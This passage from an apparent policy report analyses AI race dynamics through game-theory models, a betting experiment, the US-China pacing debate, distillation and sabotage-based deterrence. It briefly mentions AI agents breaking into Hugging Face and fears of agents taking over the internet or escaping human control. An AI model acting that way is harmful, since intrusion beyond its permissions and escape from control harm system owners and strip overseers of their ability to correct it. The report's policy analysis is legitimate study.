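Tan's players make one comparison, at the moment of launch. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, two identical firms keep improving their technology until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. Advancing the frontier (the best technology either firm has) risks a disaster that ends all profits for both. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

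A firm deciding whether to continue for another month weighs the percentage by which continuing would raise its future profits against the chance of losing them all. Suppose another month raises profits by 4 per cent for a firm level with its rival, but by only 2 per cent for a firm whose rival never started, because that firm already has most of the market. Suppose also that the monthly risk starts near zero and rises by half a percentage point each month. A firm with no serious rival would stop in month 4, and a firm level with its rival would stop in month 8 if it expected the rival to stand still.

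Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the frontier always reaches at least month 4 and never passes month 8. It doesn't pass month 8 because a firm that saw its rival stop then would stop too, so each can stop without falling behind. An agreement to stop together in month 6 would fail, because each firm would gain by going a little further once the other had stopped. Either one firm stops early and the other continues alone, stopping before month 8, or both continue to month 8.

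Both firms would do better if they stopped together earlier. A firm that is level with its rival expects to gain 4 per cent by pulling ahead, but its rival is advancing too, so the firm misses out on much of that gain.

### Noticing late and trusting little

A firm may take time to notice that its rival has stopped. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, taking one unit of time as a year, racing brings a disaster after a year on average. Stopping at the same time is worth ten years of current profit to each firm, while racing forever is worth about 1.2 years. A firm that stops alone gets only about 0.7 if its rival never notices. If firms take more than fifteen years on average to notice that a rival has stopped, neither gains by stopping first, so racing forever can be an equilibrium.

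The limit on the lag is long because racing is very dangerous in this example and mutual restraint is very valuable. With a lag below that limit, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, because a firm that keeps racing gains ground until it notices that its rival has stopped. Both therefore race a little past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the lag is short, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to it, so halving the lag about halves the upper bound on the expected overshoot.

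Trust matters as well, because a rival might be a firm that will never stop, whatever happens. With an average lag of two years, their formulas give three zones:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms stop at once, or both race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

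If each firm has a 50 per cent chance of being willing, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 per cent. These thresholds are low, and the fifteen-year limit is long, because racing is dangerous. If it were less dangerous, firms would need more trust before they stopped.

Faster detection does not always help. Suppose each firm has about an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. With an average detection lag of three years, two willing firms can stop together. With a lag of one year they cannot, because proof that the other had stopped would arrive soon enough that each prefers to keep racing until it has it. With a lag of six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival would soon follow. An agreement to publish more about each firm's progress could therefore do harm if it shortened the lag too little, for example from three years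 to one.

### Pausing while the follower catches up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) allow one firm to start ahead and let both firms slow down and speed up as often as they like. They also add a safety level, which represents the most capable AI system the world can handle at a given time. This level rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can increase its AI's capability at top speed. Risk depends on how far the best system exceeds the safety level, so the risk continues during a pause until safety has caught up.

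In the pacing profile, the follower always develops at full speed. The leader races until the frontier is a certain distance above the safety level, then pauses until safety or the follower catches up. Once the firms are level and safety has caught up, they advance together at the speed of safety. The leader may choose a distance of zero and slow down immediately, or it may prefer to race a little further first, which gives it more profit while the follower closes the gap.

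Suppose the safety level rises at half of top speed, and the leader's system is exactly at that level and one month of full-speed work ahead of the follower's. The leader slows to half speed to stay at the safety level, and the follower, working at full speed, catches up after two months. The leader gives up its entire lead, unlike the leader in the 2016 model, which gives up some of its lead for safety and still wins.

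The leader makes this sacrifice because it expects the follower to slow down once they are level. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, a leader whose rival will never slow down gets 0.3448 for each unit of its starting profit if it races from the start and 0.3396 if it slows down, so it races. In this model, a leader is also less likely to pause if its system is far above the safety level than if it is only slightly above it, because waiting for safety to catch up could take too long.

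The risk needed to make a firm slow down depends on how much profit growth it would lose. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent and a year of full-speed progress by its rival lowers them by 10 per cent. If both race, profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and if both advance at half speed, they grow by 5 per cent. Pacing together therefore costs each firm 5 percentage points of growth a year, and is worthwhile only if racing brings a yearly risk of disaster above 5 per cent. A leader that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing loses 10 points, so it does this only if the risk is above 10 per cent. Between 5 and 10 per cent, both racing and pacing are possible outcomes, though both firms would prefer pacing.

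Faster safety research reduces these losses, because the firms have to slow down less. If safety rose at 90 per cent of top speed, the two thresholds would fall from 5 and 10 per cent to 1 and 2 per cent.

### When rivals cannot see internal models

So far, each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh now suppose that a new system stays internal for a fixed time before release, and that rivals learn of it only when it comes out. If this gap is six months, a firm that secretly races while its rival advances at half speed builds a three-month lead before the rival can respond. A longer gap makes cheating more attractive.

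If firms also discount future profits by 30 per cent a year, and any system above the safety level brings a constant yearly risk, their formula gives these limits on the gap:

| Yearly risk of disaster while above the safety level | Longest gap between internal and public systems at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 4% | None, because both firms prefer to race |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7.5% | About 2 years and 8 months |
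| 12% | No limit |

Racing is a possible outcome in every row. The gap matters only at the middle levels of risk, where firms would pace if they trusted what they saw. An outside evaluator that reported on a developer's internal models could make pacing possible at those levels by shortening the gap. Unlike the players in Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to cheating by racing too, but only if they see it.

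The calculation probably understates the danger of hidden models. It assumes that an internal system brings neither profit nor risk until it is released, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were testing a model that OpenAI had not released.

### What a common rule would change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering work behind new AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three equal labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and labs that finish sooner are more likely to win a commercial prize.

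| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule, set to maximise the labs' joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may delay the end by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

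Most of the first row is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts about AI. He used the example's figure for the risk under strict safety reviews, about 40 per cent, to estimate how quickly safety research reduces danger. He assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then set the importance of arriving early to the level that makes them choose that share. Given these inputs, the model assumes that the takeoff lasts 18 months without a common rule and calculates how much longer it would last with one.

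The 69-month figure also comes from an extreme policy. A share of 0.06 per cent nearly ends capability research, and the takeoff finishes within six years only because Gan assumes each lab's computing power keeps doubling every six months. The 12-month limit is closer to the pauses developers have discussed, and it leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### Why the labs race

A lab in Gan's model accepts another month of delay only if it removes enough danger. Under the common rule, the month must lower the total hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of disaster, by 0.25 per cent to offset receiving the rewards a month later. A lab that slows down alone loses as much from the delay but removes only a third as much danger as three labs slowing down together, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75 per cent. The fear of losing the prize raises the required reduction by another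 7.5, to about 8.3 per cent.

The contest for the prize has this effect even though arriving first is far from decisive. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55 per cent chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three labs are level.

Removing the contest, as in the second row of the table, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it causes, the risk falls to 33 per cent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then brings only 39 per cent of the improvement. The two shares average 65 per cent, or 44 per cent if the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead of 75. Gan's claim that the contest explains most of the race therefore holds at the 75 per cent risk he starts from, but not at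 25 per cent.

A lab that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three labs. If it cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That drop is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if every lab followed it. Races with more labs are also shorter and riskier. Two labs take about 28 months and run a 53 per cent risk, while four take under 15 months and run an 81 per cent risk.

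Gan finds one other way to reach the coordinated pace. If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the American president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, a team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. It is voluntary and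 carries no penalties, though according to its text, turning the steps into law might make sense later.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab can still choose how much capability research to do and gains as much as before from finishing early. Audits might persuade the labs to spend more on safety, but in the model they would use some of the extra safety to go faster. If all three raised their safety spending from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power, they would raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving none for customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited speed.

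The first part of this conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan built the model. In it, labs change speed only when the rewards or the danger change, and the accord does not change the rewards. The model also leaves out what an audit might discover. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results in safety tests, and an outside auditor might cause more such delays.

The accord does not require companies to publish their audit results. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, an auditor who reports only to the company leaves rivals as unsure about its internal models as before. The audits would do more to make pacing possible if rivals could see the results.

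### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

All these models assume that firms calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simple race for money. It recruited 471 people online, and the main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each player represented a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further won a £2 bonus, and tied players split it.

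A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A small lead could therefore be very valuable. Under the 90 per cent maximum, a player who chose unsafe development in one round out of nine against a rival who never did would win the whole bonus and run a 10 per cent risk of losing it.

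Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one. But players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56 per cent of the time after the first round. A group added later, with the 10 per cent maximum, chose it 64 per cent of the time. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

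The clearest pattern was that players appeared to copy each other. After controlling for race position and the player's own previous choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the rival had just made one. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms respond to racing by racing. However, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for such patterns only after their predictions had failed, and the data do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

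The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen safe development, being a step further ahead reduced a player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and in only one of the four main regressions that included race position. In the two simpler regressions, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to take risks. The pattern also seemed to reverse among players who had just made an unsafe choice when their rival had not.

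The experiment also leaves out the shared disaster that is central to the other models, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. It tests how people respond to competition with a private penalty, as in Tan's proposal for liability. Most choices were still unsafe even with a 90 per cent maximum.

### Which results allow for a gap between rivals?

Tan's main result requires rivals whose launches would be equally risky. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* start out identical, and a gap opens only after one of them has stopped for good. Gan's labs are also equal, so the 18 and 69 months describe a race without a clear leader. His calculation of one lab's restraint is the closest to a real leader's decision about whether to slow down, but that lab starts with no lead and falls behind by choice.

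Armstrong and his co-authors' 2016 model and Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* both allow one competitor to lead, and in both the leader may slow down. In the 2016 model the leader keeps enough of its lead to win, while in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it gives up the lead and relies on the follower to slow down too. Both firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* have the same top speed, so the leader is ahead but not faster.

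Like the faster army in the opening example, a developer with a higher top speed than its rival might lose less by pausing, because it could win back its lead. It could also build a larger lead in secret, which would make its promise to slow down harder to believe. These models don't show which effect would be stronger.

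## Can the United States slow down without China overtaking it?

In several of these models, firms would slow down if they could count on their rivals to do the same. In 2026, many people in the AI industry began saying this publicly. A common reply was that China would keep going and overtake the United States.

### The proposal and its reception

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, examined the three claims behind the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to pace it is a good response. IFP found evidence for the first claim, but little on how much automation would speed up progress, and thought the other two were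 hard to measure.

IFP also thought the term "pacing" was too vague and proposed a conditional version. The government would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI more widely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on 12 September that companies had to slow down now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

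Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Current models are far more useful to study. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and he proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
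2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The second step has a limit, which *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) discusses. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead. He thought China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones, so he also wanted the United States to keep its *export controls*, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

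Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, and on 14 September he called the effort to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). He also said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). According to Garekar (*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, 2026), Trump and his allies regarded the warnings as overblown or self-serving, and Congress was too divided to act. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the country could not have a moratorium without losing its edge.

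The Chinese government objected too, but for a different reason. A foreign ministry spokesman accused Amodei of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same newspaper, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted Chinese experts who thought both American camps wanted to contain China and disagreed only about how.

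The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* makes a related criticism, that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. In that model, greater fear of a catastrophe stops the follower from sprinting, but restricting its chips does not. Amodei devoted three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing information about AI accidents with China.

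### How far ahead is the United States?

Researchers usually measure the American lead over China in months, by checking how much earlier American models reached the scores of the best Chinese models. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average of about seven months, according to an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

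Epoch AI dates each model by its public release, which probably understates the American lead. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. The ChinaTalk analyst adds about two months for this, bringing the estimated lead to nine months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports a lower range of three to six months.

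IFP made its estimate from computing power instead of test scores. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months through *distillation*, which means training on the answers of a more capable model. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap estimated from test scores.

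This agreement gives the estimate some support, but IFP had little evidence about how much distillation helps. It relied partly on experiments by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Hindustan Times describes one result in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model. However, a small model copying a much stronger one from the same company may gain more than a large model copying a foreign rival.

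Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, considers the lead in months less important than the lead in computing power. He puts that at nine to one. His figure and IFP's compare different things:

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | Each country's computing power for AI | Parrack |
| 16 to 1 | What the top labs in each country can use | IFP |
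| 3.5 to 1 | One leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |

A country's total includes chips that its top labs do not use, so the ratio between the labs can be higher than the ratio between the countries. The 3.5 is lower because a leading Chinese lab seems to have a larger share of its country's chips than a leading American lab. The estimates of 16 and 3.5 are harder to reconcile, because both could be right only if the American total were spread over several times as many labs as the Chinese total. The two estimates therefore probably also differ in method.

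Research speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power gives about 1.9 times the research speed when both labs have equally capable AI. Since 1.9 is close to the square root of 3.5, this suggests a rule of thumb that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed.

Under that rule, an American lab could match a Chinese lab's speed with about 29 per cent of its computing power. With 57 per cent, it would be using twice the Chinese lab's computing power and working about 1.4 times as fast, leaving 43 per cent for safety and security. The American lab would move more slowly than it could, but its lead would still grow.

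### Why a slower leader may also slow the follower

Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones, even though a lab that researches nearly twice as fast as its rival should pull steadily further ahead. *Drafting* may explain much of this. The ChinaTalk analyst takes the word from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind and can keep up with less effort. In AI, it means that a follower moves faster by using what the leader has already released, shown to work or accidentally revealed.

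Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is the best-known form of copying. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods. A Chinese company that trains on the finished model's answers can skip much of this computation. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. China's commerce ministry called similar American accusations groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

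Followers also save money by using methods that the leader has already shown to work, and can buy training data and practice tasks a few months later for a fraction of the original price. They read American researchers' blog posts, and spies may steal secrets. For these reasons, the ChinaTalk analyst suspects that drafting is worth somewhat more than IFP's 6.5 months.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the lead that matters is the one the United States would have after slowing down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that rest on China's own chips, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through drafting. Only the second kind would grow more slowly if American labs slowed down.

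Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and works at half speed for six months, so that it makes three months of progress. What is left of its lead depends on how much the follower slows down:

| The follower's speed | Its progress in six months | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, because it doesn't depend on the leader | 6 months | 6 months |
| Three quarters, because half of its progress depends on the leader | 4.5 months | 7.5 months |
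| Half speed, because all of its progress depends on the leader | 3 months | 9 months |

The leader keeps most of its lead in every case, because six months at half speed sets it back only three months. Amodei's extra year or two is harder to get. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months at full speed or 24 months at half speed, and the follower would reach it in 21 months at full speed. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower doesn't slow down, the follower gets there first. If the follower slows to three quarters of its speed, it takes 28 months, so the leader gets its extra year and is still first.

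To gain two extra years, the leader would have to work at a third of its speed and would arrive after 36 months. A follower that depends on the leader for half of its progress would work at two thirds of its own speed and arrive after about 32 months. With drafting this strong, the leader could therefore take one extra year without an agreement and still arrive first, but not two.

The example leaves out two things. A follower nine months behind can still learn from nine months of the leader's work, so it would not slow down as soon as the leader did. The pace of research at full speed may also change. Once AI does most of the research, a lead could compound so quickly that the leader would stay ahead even at half speed, unless the follower reached that stage while the leader held back.

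Events in late 2026 provide some evidence of how much Chinese companies depend on American models. Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to hide their models' full reasoning and to block accounts that seemed to be harvesting answers. Anthropic said early results showed distillers collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data. In November, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had missed the planned date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter partly blamed the safeguards. Z.AI still released a smaller model that month.

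One late model is weak evidence, particularly since the United States had also just made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Z.AI's rival Moonshot expected that losing this access entirely would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the combined restrictions could widen China's gap with the United States to as much as nine months.

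The safeguards may not last either. Resellers outside the United States give Chinese users access to Claude, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects its programming ability less than its mathematical ability, because users have to receive the code. A Chinese lab can run that code and train on what works.

Successful safeguards against distillation would widen the American lead and so give the United States more time. They would also weaken part of the case for slowing down alone, because a follower that can no longer copy the leader's models would not slow down just because the leader did. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. His reported reason was that copying Claude could help ByteDance keep closing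 the gap but would make it hard to overtake Claude.

Chinese companies also make advances of their own. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, recalls saying that their models "are not excellent only because of distillation" (Transpacifica, *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*). Nobody has measured how a large American slowdown would affect Chinese progress, so the middle row of the table is an assumption.

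### Developing more slowly or releasing later

The ChinaTalk analyst separates two policies that people often confuse. One limits AI development, for example by capping the computing power companies devote to it or restricting the use of AI in AI research. The other lets companies keep building but makes them test new models for longer before releasing them.

Limits on development reduce the leader's lead, though perhaps by less than it seems. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so IFP's figure of 13 months works out to a little over three months per doubling. If American labs gave up half of the computing power they use for development, their advantage would fall from 16-fold to 8-fold and their lead from 13 months to about 10. They would have to give up three quarters to lose half of the 13 months.

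The size of the remaining lead again depends on drafting. If drafting always recovers half of the follower's disadvantage, giving up three quarters of the computing power leaves the leader about three months ahead. If drafting is worth a fixed 6.5 months, no lead remains. IFP did not design its estimate for this purpose, but the two assumptions are not interchangeable once the leader slows down.

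Delaying releases works differently. Suppose learning from released American models saves Chinese labs six months, and American companies keep each new model to themselves for six months longer. Chinese labs would have only older models to learn from, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. Anyone who compared only the models on sale might think China was catching up, because the better American models would not have been released yet.

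American companies would lose sales during such a delay, although the ChinaTalk analyst doubts that all the lost customers would go to Chinese companies. The larger drawback is that a company could still use the model for its own research, so the delay would do little about Amodei's main fear.

In November, Amodei therefore suggested a third kind of delay, in a set of principles for American legislation. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. The company could presumably sell the model in the meantime, which would help followers use the leader's progress to keep up.

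Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic had promised to try a 14-day wait, which would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if it lasted throughout the period. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days.

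These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty, but a two-month delay is well within a lead of seven to nine months, even if China does not slow down. The measures Amodei had proposed by then would put the US lead at less risk than the extra year or two he hoped for.

### What could erase the lead?

Parrack's argument depends on the United States keeping its advantage in chips. China might pool its companies' computing power in one national project, while competition law and rivalry kept American companies from doing the same. Parrack answers that each leading American lab could match such a project with a small part of its own computing power.

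Suppose China has 1 unit of chips and the United States has 9, and China puts half of its chips, 0.5 units, into one research project. An American lab with a fifth of the American total would have 1.8 units and could match the project with 28 per cent of them. The United States would then have 8.5 units left for other uses and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. The reply is strong as long as the nine-to-one ratio is right and the American lab is willing to use its chips this way.

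Export controls might also fail through smuggling, renting computing power abroad or a change of policy in Washington. By the rule of thumb from IFP's figures, quadrupling their computing power would let Chinese labs close about 6.5 of the 13 months, as much as distillation recovers now. A leader that had already used several months of its lead for safety could then be level or behind.

Supporters of pacing reply that the United States should tighten export controls while it slows down. IFP recommends closing gaps in the rules on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Amodei supports three bills with similar aims. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. The plan would then depend on controls that several administrations would have to maintain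 and that China resents.

Theft of a model could erase the American lead over China in a day. Parrack calls the lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy the models, and notes that the leading labs are not on course to protect themselves from a foreign government. He sees this as a reason for pacing, because a slower race would give the labs time to improve their security. A lab that keeps racing with poor security would soon have a more capable model to steal. But delay helps only if the labs spend the time on security, and thieves could use the extra time too. If China did obtain an equal model, Parrack thinks the United States could still run about nine times as many copies as China could.

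Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow progress overall, because careful companies avoid accidents that force them to stop. OpenAI's setbacks in 2026 partly support this. But its two training pauses lasted less than a month in total, while six months at half speed would mean losing three months of progress. Accidents would have to become considerably worse before avoiding them made up for a slowdown of that size.

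People who expect China to win sometimes also point to its electricity, researchers and data, but these seem unlikely to let it overtake a leader that slows down for a few months. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, addresses all three in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity is little help without advanced chips. Famous researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies train largely on the same mostly Western internet text as American ones.

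### What would the lead be worth?

All the calculations so far assume that a lead is worth protecting. Bauschard, who teaches debate, agrees that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves but asks what they would be leading in. One country may have the best model while the other has more robots or uses AI in more factories. Drones need minerals, factories and trained crews as well as AI. He argues that a gap matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by enabling cyberattacks that the victim can't detect or repair.

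Webster thinks each country already leads in some sense. American models can do some tasks that Chinese models cannot, but many Chinese models are free to download and run on the user's own computers, which allows other uses.

Parrack partly answers Bauschard by considering computing power as well as model quality. If the two countries had equally good AI, nine times the computing power would let the United States run nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every attacker in cyberspace. This does not settle the question about factories, where China may be stronger, but it makes losing a few months' lead look less dangerous than Amodei suggests, and so makes slowing down look safer.

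Bauschard also objects that Amodei treats AI as something that might escape human control when he discusses safety, but as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. If nobody can control the system, a country gains nothing by building it first. Amodei answers that AI can be built safely with enough care, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also fears that Chinese projects would neglect safety, so he wants a careful developer to be first.

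Lifland accepts that uncontrolled AI is the main danger, and he thinks the American lead is much too short to remove it, because making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. In his view, the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long safety will take. The American lead might be long enough for one year of safety work but, by any measure, not for ten.

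American officials and analysts also disagree about how large a lead would make slowing down acceptable. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should first get further ahead so that it could be more comfortable slowing down. When she asked how far, nobody had a clear answer. If the government always wants a larger lead first, it will never slow down. Qian concluded that the obstacle is partly psychological, because each new Chinese success revives the fear of losing, regardless of what the tests show.

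A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of the magazine Foreign Policy, that if China's leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the lead became permanent. Their motive would be preventive, like Moltke's in 1912.

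## Can threats of sabotage or an agreement make waiting safe for both sides?

A country that is losing the race to advanced AI can try to speed up, but it can also threaten to stop the leader's project before it succeeds or seek an agreement that holds both countries back. Either approach would have to protect both sides, which speed alone cannot do.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage could hold back the race, a situation it calls *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang.

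### Threatening the leader's project

The argument begins with the fear that whoever gains a decisive advantage could break any promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think the most likely route to such an advantage is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation designs the next. The developer would also be more likely to lose control of its AI at this stage, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

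Hendrycks and Khoja think that rivals would have both the ability and the motive to interfere with each other's AI projects. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres too large to hide easily, and a developer in a race can hardly spare the time and money to protect them. A state that expects its rivals to disrupt any bid for dominance has less reason to attempt one. Each side would then have to develop AI at a pace the other could tolerate.

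Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would act before its rival's project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme and call it preemption. In this report's terms, it would usually be a preventive attack, because the rival might have no plan to use its AI against anyone.

The follower can hold off on attacking as long as it can detect a recursion, decide what to do and act before the recursion ends. Suppose it would take three months to notice that a recursion had begun and one month to act. If the recursion lasts a year, the follower can let it begin and still stop it eight months before the end. If it lasts three months, the follower would have to attack before it began, based on a forecast. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks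 and Khoja answer that most projections run from months to years.

They also recommend ways to keep the threats from causing a war. A state would start with mild interference and escalate in steps it had explained beforehand. Governments would keep discussing which kinds of AI research they would not tolerate, and would open their projects to some inspection. They would avoid fortifying those projects so heavily that a rival might suspect a bid for dominance.

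### Would the threat slow anyone down?

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects that it would lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China interferes enough to delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
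| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

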